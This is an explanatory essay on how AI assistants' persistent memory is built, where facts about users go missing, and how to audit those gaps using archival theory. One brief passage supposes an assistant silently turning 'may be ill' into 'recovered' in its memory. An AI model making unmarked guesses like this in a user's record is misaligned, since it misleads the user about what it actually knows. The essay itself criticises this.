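# What AI assistants' memories leave out, and how to check for the gaps

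## How an AI assistant builds a record of a person

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. Each runs on a language model, a network trained to produce text, and the model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Since 2024 all three companies have added persistent memory, which is information about a user that an assistant keeps after one conversation and can use in another. Someone who mentions in March that she eats no meat can ask for dinner ideas in May and get vegetarian recipes without repeating herself. Software stores some text about the user and later gives part of it to the model along with the new question.

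An assistant's record of a user is everything it holds about them and can draw on later, whether or not the user can see it. The record is never complete, because software selects what goes in, rewrites it and sometimes discards it. OpenAI tells users on its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* that memory does not keep every detail of every conversation.

In an audit of such a record, an outside examiner or the user compares what it contains with what it should contain. A gap is something the auditor thinks should be in the record but isn't. Looking for gaps takes some knowledge of how the record is made, because a fact can be lost at several points, and the user sees only an answer that doesn't take it into account, whichever point that was.

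### Four ways to build a memory

The simplest design is a list of separate saved facts. One example in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* is "Remember that I don't own a car". The user can read the list line by line and delete any errors. But a fact gets onto the list only if a person or a program flags it at the time.

In a second design, a background process reads many conversations and writes a profile of the user without relying on flags. It revises the profile as new conversations come in. This captures things users mention without asking the assistant to remember them, but users don't see the selection happen.

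Other systems keep old conversations whole and search them when a question seems to call for it. Claude does this for paying users through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds stored passages that match the request and adds them to what the model reads. This preserves the user's exact words, but the model reads them only if a search finds them. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, liked this design when he compared it with ChatGPT's in September 2025. Claude's searches appeared on the screen, whereas ChatGPT loaded details of earlier conversations into the start of every new one. Both companies have since rebuilt their memory systems.

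The last design builds its record from sound and images. Gemini Live, the spoken mode of Gemini, lets a user talk and share a camera view or screen, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists recordings and transcripts of these sessions among the data Google collects. A recording may begin a few seconds before the user says the activation phrase, and a similar noise can start one by accident. The record is still partial. For example, Google stores location only as an area of more than three square kilometres with at least a thousand users in it. Anthropic took a similar approach on 12 November 2026 with Claude Meetings, in which Claude joins a video call as a visible participant and takes notes.

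### How the products changed

ChatGPT has used several of these designs in under three years. OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of users in February 2024 (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024) and launched the feature that April as "saved memories". ChatGPT wrote these only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of the current system, compares the old one to a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

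The notes also became outdated. OpenAI's own example, in Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*, is a list with both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle".

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming" that draws on past chats. The first version only supplemented the list of saved memories, and OpenAI says it was never good enough to stand alone. A new version replaced that arrangement in June 2026. It synthesizes memory from many conversations, revises it over time, and shows the user a memory summary, which is a page giving an overview of what the product remembers. Some users can still switch back to the old list. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user who wanted the list back wrote that it had served as a "lightweight configuration layer" for the assistant and that losing it was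 disruptive.

Claude's memory used to be a summary that software rebuilt every 24 hours. On 10 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the company replaced it with separate entries that Claude reads and updates during a conversation. Since 25 August, users have been able to open these entries by topic and edit or delete them. Some Enterprise customers may still have the daily summary.

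Gemini draws what Google calls personalized insights from a user's saved chats and, if the user allows it, from connected services such as Gmail. Its memory summary is the newest of the three. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page that sorts details under headings such as relationships and work, with a history of changes. Google officially limits the page to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge opened it from a free account abroad.

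By late 2026 the three products differed in ways that matter to anyone looking for gaps:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the record grows | A background process synthesizes past chats; some users keep a saved list instead | Software writes topic entries during the chat; paying users can also search old chats | Software draws insights from saved chats and connected apps |
| What the user can open | A memory summary that leaves some details out | The topic entries themselves | A memory summary with a history of changes |
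| After the user deletes a chat | A saved memory from that chat can remain | Entries from that chat remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalize answers |

### One remark, from life to answer

A user rearranging a work trip might mention that she would like to be home by Friday because her sister has been having tests and may be ill, though it is probably nothing. The companies describe what their systems keep in memory, so most of the losses below are inferences from those descriptions.

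The event was a phone call two nights earlier, in which the user's sister sounded frightened. The assistant did not hear the call. The user mentions it in half a sentence while asking for a different flight, and that request shapes what they say about it.

Capture is the step that turns something said, done or seen into data the assistant receives. In this example, the assistant receives typed words. If the user had spoken to Gemini Live instead, the recording might also have included a hesitation before "probably nothing", but a plain transcript would most likely have left it out.

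In the next step, writing, software selects from the captured data and stores facts, topics or summaries. The remark about a sister who may be ill is a poor candidate for storage. ChatGPT's 2024 design would probably not have stored it, since it contains no cue to remember anything. Anthropic's advice for people who use Claude in Slack, the workplace messaging program, describes memory there as "a curated note, not a transcript" that works best for stable facts, and the sister's illness is unconfirmed and could change. Claude also does not store health topics by default, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, but the rule refers to "your health", so it is unclear whether it covers a sister's.

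If the software does write something, it might write "user's sister is ill", which drops the hedge, or "user needs to be home by Friday", which keeps the errand but leaves out the sister. Summaries tend to drop such details. Translation can also lose them. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, asked Gemini in Afrikaans to remember that she had two cats, and the fact appeared in English in her memory summary. A hedge about somebody's health might not survive translation as easily, though Ellis did not test one.

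A user's settings can exclude a conversation before the assistant selects what to remember. A temporary chat in ChatGPT creates no memories. If a Claude user pauses memory, conversations held during the pause are never added to memory, even after she turns it back on. ChatGPT, however, may later create memories from chats that took place while memory was off, if they are still in the user's history.

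A saved entry can still change. In OpenAI's main example of a later update, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the month is over. That works because the trip has an end date. The assistant knows of no end date for the sister's tests, so an update process might keep "may be ill" for a year, delete it as out of date, or, without evidence, change it to say that she is ill or well. OpenAI reports a substantial improvement on questions whose right answer changes over time, but its published examples all have a known end date, like the Singapore trip.

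Product updates can also cause memories to be lost. When Anthropic moved users to the new entries, it let them export their old memory until 9 September 2026 and told anyone who thought something was missing to paste it back in, which helps only people who notice the loss.

Retrieval is the step at which software fetches part of the record for a new question. OpenAI states that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when context is likely to help. Somebody planning a family holiday does not use the word "tests", so a search may well miss the remark. A search in Claude covers either the chats outside all projects (separate workspaces) or the chats inside a single project, so a search from an ordinary chat cannot find a remark made while planning the trip in a project. Gemini Live also had a limit until 2026, as Google's older instructions ruled out using saved information in spoken conversations.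 Around June that year, 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026) reported that Live could use memories of past chats.

The model then has to use what it has received. Its answer may ignore the sister, or suit her without mentioning her. ChatGPT can list the sources of a personalized answer below it, but OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor. Google says that Gemini's label for saved information sometimes appears by mistake.

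### Four failures that look the same

In December the user asks for ideas for a family holiday, and the assistant proposes a week of high-altitude hiking for everyone, including her sister. The user concludes that the assistant forgot, but four different sequences of events could have led to that answer.

The remark may never have entered the record. It may have been recorded, but a later update overwrote it or somebody deleted it. It may still be in the record, but the software did not retrieve it for a question about holidays. Or the software may have retrieved it, and the model produced the hiking plan anyway. Only the first two are gaps in the record, and only if the auditor had decided that the record should contain the remark. In the other two cases, telling the assistant about the sister again may add a duplicate entry without fixing the problem.

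Users can produce the third and fourth histories deliberately through product controls. As of March 2026, Google let users switch off personalization for a single Gemini chat. Gemini then used no stored information about the user in that chat, but still saved the chat for use in others. ChatGPT's option "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a subject but leaves the source in place. A user who chose it and later forgot would see what looks like a gap in the record.

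The record includes whatever the assistant can draw on, so two people with identical conversations can also have different records. Suppose a Claude user's topic entries leave out a remark she made about her sister in an old chat. On a paid plan, the assistant can still search that chat, so the remark is in her record and the failure is in retrieval. The free plan has no search of past chats, so there the omission is a gap in her record.

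In its published tests, OpenAI asks ChatGPT questions that require a fact about the user and scores whether the responses use that fact correctly. This is a sensible way to judge a product, but the tests were not designed to show where a fact was lost. A low score could come from a failure at any step between capture and use, so it does not measure what is missing from the record.

If the sister appears in the memory summary, the record includes her. If she doesn't, ChatGPT's record may still include her, because OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary. A better test is to ask a direct question in a new chat without giving away the answer, such as "What have I told you about my family's health?" A correct reply shows that the record holds the remark and that the holiday answer failed at a later step. A blank reply is weaker evidence that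 the remark is missing, because retrieval can fail on a direct question too. Ellis found that asking Gemini what it remembers gives inconsistent results and does not always bring out everything it has stored. Deletion makes the replies even harder to interpret. After she told Gemini to remove the fact about her cats, it could no longer say how many she had, but it retained a trace showing that she had edited something about cats.

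## Deciding what counts as a gap: lessons from archives

If the assistant's record really contains nothing about the sister and her tests, whether that is a gap depends on what the user wants the record for. The absence matters little if she uses the assistant only to book flights and repair spreadsheets, but it is a fault if she also plans family visits with it. An auditor has to settle what the record is for, and who decides that, before opening it.

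Archivists have argued for a century about what counts as a gap, because they can keep only a fraction of what offices and individuals produce. They usually call what goes missing a silence. The Society of American Archivists, in its dictionary entry *archival silence*, defines it as a gap in the historical record caused by the absence or distortion of documents, whether intended or not. Some find the word too gentle, and Moss and Thomas, in *Archival Silences*, ask whether it suits the destruction and concealment of records. These writers were writing about archives and written history, so applying their ideas to an assistant's record of one person is an inference, and it doesn't hold in every respect.

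### Four moments at which silence enters

In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued that silences enter history at four moments: when people make sources, when they assemble sources into archives, when they retrieve facts to build a narrative, and when they decide in retrospect what was significant.

One of his cases is Colonel Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born slave who became a rebel commander in the Haitian Revolution of 1791. In the summer of 1802 the leading black generals, including Henry Christophe, were fighting for the French. Sans Souci broke with the French and fought them from the northern mountains. The French commander wrote to Napoleon that he had lost 400 men in a one-day offensive against Sans Souci. When the generals changed sides again, Sans Souci refused to serve under them. He eventually agreed to talks, and at one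 meeting Christophe's soldiers killed him with bayonets.

Very little of this reached the sources. In the papers that the French general Rochambeau preserved, Trouillot counts one entry on Colonel Sans Souci, eleven on Christophe and more than fifty on Fressinet, a minor French general. No portrait of the colonel is known. Trouillot blames the omissions made in assembling archives more on the accepted rules of the trade than on anyone's wish to leave the colonel out. More was lost in retrieval, because most historians mentioned him without his rank, origins and first name, which had long been available in print. Later writers also overlooked his significance. Christophe built a palace named Sans Souci on the site of the killing or a few yards from it, but several writers traced the name to Frederick the Great's palace at Potsdam. A French general who had talked with Christophe about the colonel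 mentioned the palace sixty pages later in his memoirs without connecting the two.

In an assistant, sources are made when the user says something and the system captures it. Archives are assembled when memories are written, and later when they are edited or deleted. Retrieval corresponds directly, and significance enters when the model uses or ignores what it has received. Trouillot counts silences at all four moments, but an audit of the record covers the first two.

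He also warned that the moments overlap and are only tools for thinking. In ChatGPT's background synthesis, for example, a single process judges what matters and writes it down. The last moment can also affect the first. If the holiday plan ignores the sister and the user doesn't correct it, the next conversation contains less about her, and the next synthesis has less information about her to use.

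Another of Trouillot's examples shows how a silence can arise even when nobody is careless or wants to hide something. Planters in the Caribbean under-recorded the births of enslaved children, even though births mattered greatly to their supply of labour. Many infants died, so it was simpler to leave a baby out of the books and add the child later if it survived. Slavery and racism made such bookkeeping possible, and the omission itself followed from how the accounts were kept. The stakes in an assistant's memory are nowhere near comparable, but a rule that favours stable facts works in a similar way. It leaves out the sister's tests until somebody confirms something, and if nobody does, a delay that looked reasonable becomes a permanent omission.

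Some silence is unavoidable. Trouillot compares the keeper of a chronicle to a sports commentator, who would make no sense if he reported everything that happened in the stadium. So finding that a record is incomplete is uninformative until the auditor says which missing items belonged in it. Adding material doesn't always help, either. The facts about Sans Souci were already on record, but no historian had given them a story of their own. Similarly, a provider that stores every transcript fixes the archive but may leave retrieval as poor as before.

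### Who decides what to keep

Appraisal is the archivist's decision about which records to keep. The classic dispute over it was between Hilary Jenkinson in Britain and Theodore Schellenberg in the United States. Tschan (2002) reports in *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* that Jenkinson called Schellenberg's ideas on selection "dangerous", and that Schellenberg dismissed him as "an old fossil".

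Jenkinson valued records as evidence because people had made and kept them to get their work done, with no thought of historians. He argued that an archivist who picks out the important ones adds a personal judgment and weakens that evidence, and that nobody can predict what later researchers will want anyway. He therefore held that only the office that created the papers may destroy them. What he called the Golden Rule for that office was to keep papers so complete and orderly that a successor could carry on from the files if an accident wiped out the entire staff. Towards the end of his career he admitted that selection for research was inevitable, but still did not think it was the archivist's job.

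The user of an assistant is the closest equivalent to the office that creates the records in Jenkinson's account. On his principle, the provider would keep her conversations in full and leave every deletion to her. Claude's search of old chats comes fairly close, but it still picks out a few passages for each question, so selection happens at retrieval instead of storage. Jenkinson's reason for trusting unselected papers also weakens once a user knows that the assistant remembers, because she may start phrasing things for the record, or stop saying them.

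His Golden Rule holds up better. An auditor can ask whether a different assistant, given only this record, could take over the user's affairs tomorrow. People now switch assistants in practice. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a tool that Google launched in March 2026 for moving memories from other assistants into Gemini.

Schellenberg worked with far more paper. According to a figure Tschan cites, the US government created seven times as many records between 1930 and 1952 as it had from 1776 to 1930. No government could afford to keep them all, and scholars could not have found what they needed among them. So archivists had to choose what to keep, preferably with historical training and advice from researchers. Schellenberg separated a record's usefulness to the office that made it from its usefulness to everyone else. He divided the second kind into evidence of how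 an office had worked and information about people, events and conditions. In *Informational Values*, Schellenberg (1956) held that most modern public records in archives are worth keeping for such information.

A provider that followed Schellenberg would choose what to keep and state which later uses it was keeping it for. His distinction between evidence and information also helps identify a gap that an audit of personal facts could easily miss. A record may include the user's job, diet and home town but nothing about what the assistant advised her to do. She would need a record of that advice if she wanted to know in December why the assistant had steered her towards a particular clinic in May.

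Critics objected that selecting records for future research requires archivists to predict the future. The German archivist Hans Booms, whom Tschan quotes, called this "archival futurology". Software has the same problem when it writes a memory. When the user mentions her sister while changing a flight, nothing in the conversation suggests a family holiday months later. Schellenberg (1956), in *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records*, conceded that standards of appraisal can never be exact or final. Similarly, an auditor should not expect one correct list of what an assistant ought to remember.

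In *Who Controls the Past*, Helen Samuels (1986), the archivist of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a "documentation strategy". Its planners choose a topic and set its limits, recruit advisers from the people who make and use the records, and study the topic. Only then do they compare the surviving documents with what they need. The concern, she wrote, is "less what does exist than what should exist". The planners must also say what they will leave undocumented. For the history of digital computers, they might document every first-generation machine but only the key or typical later models.

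Samuels (1991), in *Improving Our Disposition*, applied the idea to single institutions, arguing that an archivist should ask what a university does before asking which office produced which files. For an assistant, that means listing what the user does with it, which might include planning family visits, cooking for guests and writing quarterly reports. The auditor then writes down what an adequate record of each activity would contain. For the visits, it might be who lives where, who can travel, and any illness that affects plans. Some items can stay off the list because they are better kept elsewhere. Samuels observed that the papers of the moon landing are spread across NASA, its contractors and several universities. Similarly, an appointment in the user's calendar may not need a second entry in the assistant's memory.

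The order of work matters most here. An auditor who begins with the stored entries will correct a wrong address or an old job title, but will find nothing there to suggest that a sister is missing.

Tschan points out that Samuels's method still relies on judgment. It moves the judgment from the documents to the topics, and people can question the choice of topics. Samuels herself accepted that planners choose by present-day values. Two auditors will therefore write different lists of what the record should contain and get different figures for coverage, the share of listed items that are in the record. The sensible precaution is to fix the list before checking the record, publish it with the result, and let the user write or at least approve it.

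### Imposed and chosen silence

A list of what a record should contain can wrongly count something as a gap when the person concerned wanted it left out. In *Of Things Said and Unsaid* (2006), Rodney Carter borrows a distinction from feminist writing on rhetoric between unnatural silences, which others impose through power, and natural silences, which people choose. A group may, for example, withhold its papers from a state archive as resistance. Carter wants archivists to fight imposed silence and respect chosen silence. He adds that they should also fight gaps the powerful leave to hide wrongdoing, even though those gaps are chosen.

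He describes one kind of imposed silence that involves no censor. A person speaks, but nobody thinks the words are worth recording because the speaker has no authority. An assistant may similarly fail to record tentative remarks, such as the half-sentence about the sister.

Carter admits that the two kinds are hard to tell apart, and product settings make this harder. A user who opens a temporary chat has clearly chosen silence. One who never touches a default setting has accepted somebody else's choice, perhaps without knowing it. A third may have stopped mentioning her sister because the assistant once brought up her sister's illness while a colleague was looking at the screen. All three records look alike to an auditor, who has to ask the user why something is missing.

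Carter also asks how anyone can prove an absence, since people who have completely forgotten something don't know to look for it. Historians work around this by searching official records for traces of people whom officials ignored or punished. The task is usually easier for an assistant's user, because she may remember what she said or still have the chats. Traces can help her too, like the one Gemini kept after Ellis deleted the fact about her cats.

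The South African archivist Verne Harris, in *Claiming Less, Delivering More* (1997), calls what archives offer "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver". Even a complete set of records would give only a narrow view of what happened. Officials destroy or lose many records, archivists keep only some of the rest, and those they keep decay. In the 1990s, South Africa's National Archives aimed to keep five percent of public records. Harris reports in *The archival sliver* (2002) that the headquarters of the National Intelligence Service deliberately destroyed an estimated 44 tons of paper and microfilm over six to eight months in 1993, shortly before apartheid ended.

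Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 percent of what a user would want an assistant to know reaches it in their chats, the assistant writes down a quarter of that, and 90 percent of those notes survive later updates. Its coverage is then 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9, or 18 percent. An auditor who compares the record only with the chats would report 22.5 percent, because that comparison leaves out whatever never reached the assistant.

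Harris still thought archives had value. He wanted archivists to explain how a file came to look as it does, including their own part in it, and to disclose what is missing. A provider could similarly tell users which kinds of statements its software tends to drop.

Repeatedly losing information about the same people does another kind of harm. The archival scholar Michelle Caswell, a co-founder of the South Asian American Digital Archive, uses the media studies term "symbolic annihilation" for what happens to members of a community when archives leave them out or misrepresent them. The teaching text *epistemic justice* lists community archives among the repairs, along with rewriting racist catalogue descriptions. The idea doesn't apply to one missing sister, but it becomes relevant if an assistant regularly stores husbands and wives but drops unmarried partners or records them as "friends".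 Even then the parallel is loose, because Caswell's subject is how communities see themselves in shared history, and an assistant's record normally has one reader.

Trying to repair such a loss carries its own risk. In her essay "Venus in Two Acts" (2008), the literary scholar Saidiya Hartman writes about a girl who died on a slave ship and about whom the archive preserves little more than a name. Hartman wanted to imagine a friendship between the girl and another who died on the same voyage, but she held back. Her method, which she calls critical fabulation, uses imagination to show what the archive makes impossible to know, without supplying an ending. Carter similarly worries that when archivists create records on behalf of others, the records may serve the archivists' wishes more than those of the people they are meant to represent.

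An assistant can fill a gap far more casually than Hartman does, for instance by changing "may be ill" to "recovered". Hartman's readers know that she is imagining, but a user who finds "sister recovered" in her memory summary has no warning that the assistant guessed. An honest entry would record the outcome as unknown and give the date the illness was last mentioned.

### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

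The comparison with archives holds best where a keeper chooses what to save by rules that the subject did not write. Gaertner examines the sample text in Google's demonstration of its import tool, labeled "a durable synthesis" of one person's memories. He observes that software, rather than the person, writes such a text from asides in months of chats, and that it reflects the system's interpretation of what the person meant. The companies then invite users to edit this account of themselves.

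Fluent answers also make it harder to see that material has been selected. In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, Finn and Khosrowi raise this concern about chatbots that help the public search archives, such as the European Parliament's Archibot. Such a chatbot can reach only the documents that somebody chose to digitize, but its quick, tidy answers may make its view of the past seem complete. Their argument is based on how these tools work and how their makers describe them, so it gives a reason to test what users believe about an assistant's memory but doesn't show what they believe.

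The comparison with archives is imperfect because an assistant's user is both the subject of the record and its reader. Colonel Sans Souci could not look himself up in Rochambeau's papers and write in the margin, but a user can open her memory summary, correct a line and add a missing one. This works better against errors than against omissions, since an error is visible in the summary. The assistant may also hold facts about her sister's health that the sister cannot read, correct or refuse, and for the sister the comparison fits almost exactly.

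Archives and assistants' memories also differ in purpose. An archive serves strangers, often long after the events, and archivists generally treat a fuller record as a better one. An assistant's memory serves a living person next week, who may want less of it kept and would have no use for much of what it forgets. Power is another difference. Trouillot, Carter and Harris wrote about slavery, states and excluded groups, and their terms are too grand for a forgotten coffee order. Moss and Thomas worry that "silence" is too mild a word for what happens to archives, but it may be too strong for a program that skipped half a sentence. The archival language becomes appropriate again when one provider's rules cause the same omission for millions of people.

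In *Lessons from Archives* (2020), Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru applied archival practice to the collections of text and images that machine learning models learn from. They argued that researchers tended to gather whatever was easy to get, and that machine learning should borrow the practices of archives, which have mission statements, written collecting policies, trained staff, and ways for communities to take part.

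Their case was about training data, which describes large populations, so applying it to one person's memory is again an inference. The written policy is the easiest part to apply to an assistant's memory. A provider's list of what it never stores is part of such a policy, but an archive's policy also states what the collection is meant to contain, and an auditor needs to know that to recognize a gap. In later work, Finn and Khosrowi examine chatbots inside archives and Gaertner examines how companies sell memory, but neither sets out a way to judge what a personal record lacks.

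### Four questions about an absence

The archival arguments suggest four questions to put to anything that seems to be missing. Was the absence expected? Who decided it? Does it follow a pattern? Does it matter for the record's purpose? Three invented cases show how the answers can come apart:

| What is missing | Expected? | Who decided? | Pattern? | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sister's tests | Partly, since the remark was tentative | Probably software, at the writing step | Unknown until the auditor checks other remarks about relatives | Yes, for family plans |
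| A job search from a temporary chat | Yes | The user | Yes, all temporary chats | No, she wanted it left out |
| A nut allergy, where the assistant stores no health topics by default | Yes | The provider, by a general rule | Yes, all health topics | Yes, for recipes |

To answer the first question, the auditor compares the absence with the provider's published rules and the user's settings. If the absence is expected, the product is working as described. An expected absence can still be a gap, as with the allergy, and the fault is then in the rule or the default setting.

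The second question separates Carter's imposed silences from his chosen ones. If the user chose to leave something out, the auditor should normally leave the matter alone. If a rule excluded it, the complaint goes to whoever wrote the rule. Often nobody decided, because the remark never reached the assistant or a program skipped it for reasons no one can reconstruct.

An auditor needs more than one case to establish a pattern, since a single lost remark about a user's sister could be chance. If the software lost twenty remarks about relatives but stored twenty about colleagues, that would suggest it treats the two kinds of people differently, provided that the user spoke about both with similar clarity. Otherwise, the auditor may only have found that the user speaks more clearly about work.

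To answer the last question, the auditor returns to the list that Samuels would have had her write at the start. An absence matters if it would make the assistant do worse at some task on the list. Even an isolated absence can be serious. If an assistant has lost its record of a single allergy, the next recipe it suggests can harm the user, though she may never have reason to notice that it forgets every joke she makes.

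## Reading the rules on what is never stored

Companies publish many of the exclusions in their memory systems, so an auditor can list the gaps to expect before opening a user's record. For each gap, the auditor notes what is missing, which rule causes it, who chose the rule, and whether the product notifies the user when it happens. The auditor also notes the user's plan, country, app version and settings, because the rules vary with them. Each help page's date is recorded too, because companies often rewrite these pages and sometimes leave old promises online.

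### Modes and settings that keep things out

Users switch on the most obvious exclusions themselves. A temporary chat in ChatGPT leaves no memories unless the user later saves it as a regular chat, which memory may draw on, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Users cannot later convert an incognito chat, Claude's equivalent, into a regular one, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. Retained copies of these chats don't feed memory, though OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days, Anthropic keeps incognito chats for 30 days by default, and Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours.

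A Claude user can also turn memory off for a single chat before sending the first message. Nothing from that chat enters memory, but the chat stays in the user's history. Anthropic says Claude can still find it there by searching, a feature available to paying users.

Turning memory off for the whole account has different effects in different products. When a user pauses Claude's memory, Claude keeps its existing memories. Microsoft's Copilot forgets its memories of past conversations when the user turns personalization off, and Microsoft says Copilot starts again with new details if the user turns personalization back on. A Copilot user who tries the switch out of curiosity could lose months of stored details.

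Workspaces can hide a fact without removing it. A Claude project uses its own memory and the user's general memory, but not the memory of other projects. ChatGPT has a stricter option, project-only memory, which stops chats inside and outside the project from drawing on each other. An auditor who checks for a fact in the wrong workspace will report it missing even though it is still stored.

Cowork, Anthropic's tool for handing Claude longer tasks, shares memory with ordinary chats when it runs in the cloud, but sessions that run on the user's own computer don't use memory. Once Claude has used a person's linked bank accounts in its Personal Finance feature, Anthropic intends Claude to save nothing from that chat and never to search it.

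At work, the employer may decide whether an assistant keeps memories. An administrator can switch off memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, and Microsoft says employees cannot turn it back on. In most organizations that joined Claude on or after 31 October 2026, memory is on by default for each member, while in older ones it is off until the member turns it on. Some employers also set a retention period, after which Claude deletes any memory entry that nobody has updated. Facts that never change are the most likely to be lost this way, because nobody needs to update them. For example, a note with the name of the user's sister could expire while one about a deadline that keeps changing survives.

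Whether these features are available also depends on the user's country, age and account. Microsoft doesn't offer Copilot's personalization in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam, or to anyone who isn't signed in. Gemini's Personal Intelligence, which draws on Gmail, Photos and other Google services, is unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence*. The feature also excludes people under 18 and work or school accounts.

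### Rules about subjects

Other exclusions depend on what the user talks about. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from August 2026, gives two such rules for Claude: a default that users can change and a fixed rule.

By default, Claude does not store information about sensitive topics such as health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity. If the user turns on the setting that allows this, Claude saves new remarks on these topics and shows a notice each time, but it does not save earlier ones. Turning the setting off removes the sensitive items it has saved.

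Under the fixed rule, Claude never saves government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks. Anthropic's current help page adds financial account numbers to the August list. The page has no date, but it is almost certainly newer because it refers to organizations created since 31 October. Anthropic presents both lists as examples, so an auditor shouldn't treat either as complete.

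Microsoft's rule is shorter and broader. The company says Copilot "does not remember demographic or other sensitive data" and filters such content out of past conversations even when personalization is on. It lists age, gender, sexual orientation, health and politics among the subjects that should not shape answers. The exception is Copilot Health, an optional feature that uses a health profile to personalize answers.

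Taken literally, the rule would drop some ordinary facts. A 70-year-old who wants exercise plans would have to give her age every time. A man who mentions his husband also discloses his sexual orientation, so it is unclear whether Copilot would remember the husband.

Google lets Gemini remember much more. On privacy pages updated on 26 October 2026, it warns that with Memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalize its answers, and it suggests a temporary chat for anything the user doesn't want remembered. Woodward (2026), a Google vice president, wrote in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini aims to avoid "proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as health, though it will discuss the subject if asked. This limits what Gemini brings up, not what Google stores, so Gemini may have a record of a user's illness even when its answer ignores it.

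### OpenAI's two answers about health

OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT are harder to reconcile. In February 2024, OpenAI wrote that it was taking steps to steer ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details" unless the user explicitly asked. It also told Fortune (2024) that it had designed memory to refuse passwords and passport numbers. In *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a help page still online for a feature that reviews a user's 2025 chats, OpenAI goes further and says it has trained ChatGPT not to remember health details unprompted. But on its main page about memory, OpenAI now warns, "Sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT."

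The contents of the two pages show that the warning is the current text. Their labels can't settle this because both show recent updates. The page with the promise explains a feature about 2025 and refers to the older memory system's settings. The main page covers the improved memory that OpenAI launched in June 2026, and OpenAI's announcement of that system contains no rule on sensitive topics. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, conversations that use ChatGPT's health plugin can create memories if the user has memory on. This includes conversations that draw on linked medical records, and it supports the same reading.

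Both statements could be true, since a model trained not to volunteer health details might still record some. But an auditor can't rely on the older statement. If a ChatGPT user's asthma is missing from her record, the auditor should treat the absence as unexpected, because nothing in OpenAI's current rules accounts for it. The same absence from Claude's memory would match how Claude is described as working under the default settings.

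ChatGPT also keeps some sensitive context outside memory. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier context that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. They concern suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. Turning memory off doesn't stop ChatGPT from using earlier conversations this way. The notes are part of the record because ChatGPT can draw on them later, but an auditor shouldn't expect to find them in the memory summary.

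### One user's list of exclusions

Suppose a Brazilian architect living in Chicago pays for Claude's Pro plan. She has coeliac disease, so she can't eat gluten, and she is waiting for a decision on her application to stay in the United States. She has switched off Claude's search of past chats, which leaves memory as her main record. In November she turns on sensitive topics. Comparing Anthropic's rules with her autumn gives this list:

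| What Claude leaves out | Rule | Who chose it | Does Claude say so at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her coeliac disease, mentioned in September | No health topics by default | Anthropic, though she could have changed it | Yes, in a notice the first time it declines a sensitive topic |
| Her religion, mentioned in October | No religious beliefs by default | Anthropic, though she could have changed it | Probably not, because that notice appears only once |
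| Her immigration status | Never stored | Anthropic | Yes |
| A job search in an incognito chat | Incognito chats leave no memory | She did | Yes, with a label and a black border |
| A budget based on her linked bank accounts | Nothing saved from such chats | Anthropic | Unclear |
| A building schedule from a Cowork session on her laptop | Local sessions don't use memory | She did, perhaps without knowing it | Unclear |
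| A new medicine, mentioned in late November on an outdated phone app | Older apps can't show the notice, so Claude doesn't save the topic | Anthropic, though updating the app would have helped | No |

She is least likely to discover the outdated app, because she has turned on the setting and has good reason to think Claude is remembering her health. The disease she mentioned in September is also still missing, because the setting doesn't cover what she said before she turned it on.

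Memory may still accurately record her job as an architect in Chicago, her manager's name, several deadlines and her preference for short emails. But her immigration case affects whether she signs a lease, changes jobs or visits her parents, and her disease affects every meal. In December she asks for flights to São Paulo and good bakeries there. Nothing in memory would prompt Claude to ask whether leaving the country could harm her application, or to notice that her disease makes bakeries a problem.

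The rules may also allow a consequence into memory while keeping out its cause. Claude could store a user's "prefers rice to pasta" as an ordinary taste and leave out the diagnosis that explains it. A rice dish with soy sauce would then fit the stored preference but make the user ill, because most soy sauce contains wheat.

These exclusions also limit how high coverage can go. Suppose the auditor lists 40 things the architect's record should contain, the rules exclude eight of them, and memory holds 24 of the other 32. Coverage is 24 out of 40, or 60 percent, and the most the rules allow is 80 percent. Among the items the rules allow, coverage is 75 percent. The auditor should report both the 60 and the 75 percent figures, since the first shows how much is missing and the second shows how well the software works within its rules.

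*ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (Axios, 2025) describes a case that suggests how a rule against storing health information could harm users. Wadsworth Kaplan asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four, but ChatGPT recommended five, adding one because of lab results she had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. This is a single case in which an assistant remembered health information, so the harm from forgetting it is an inference.

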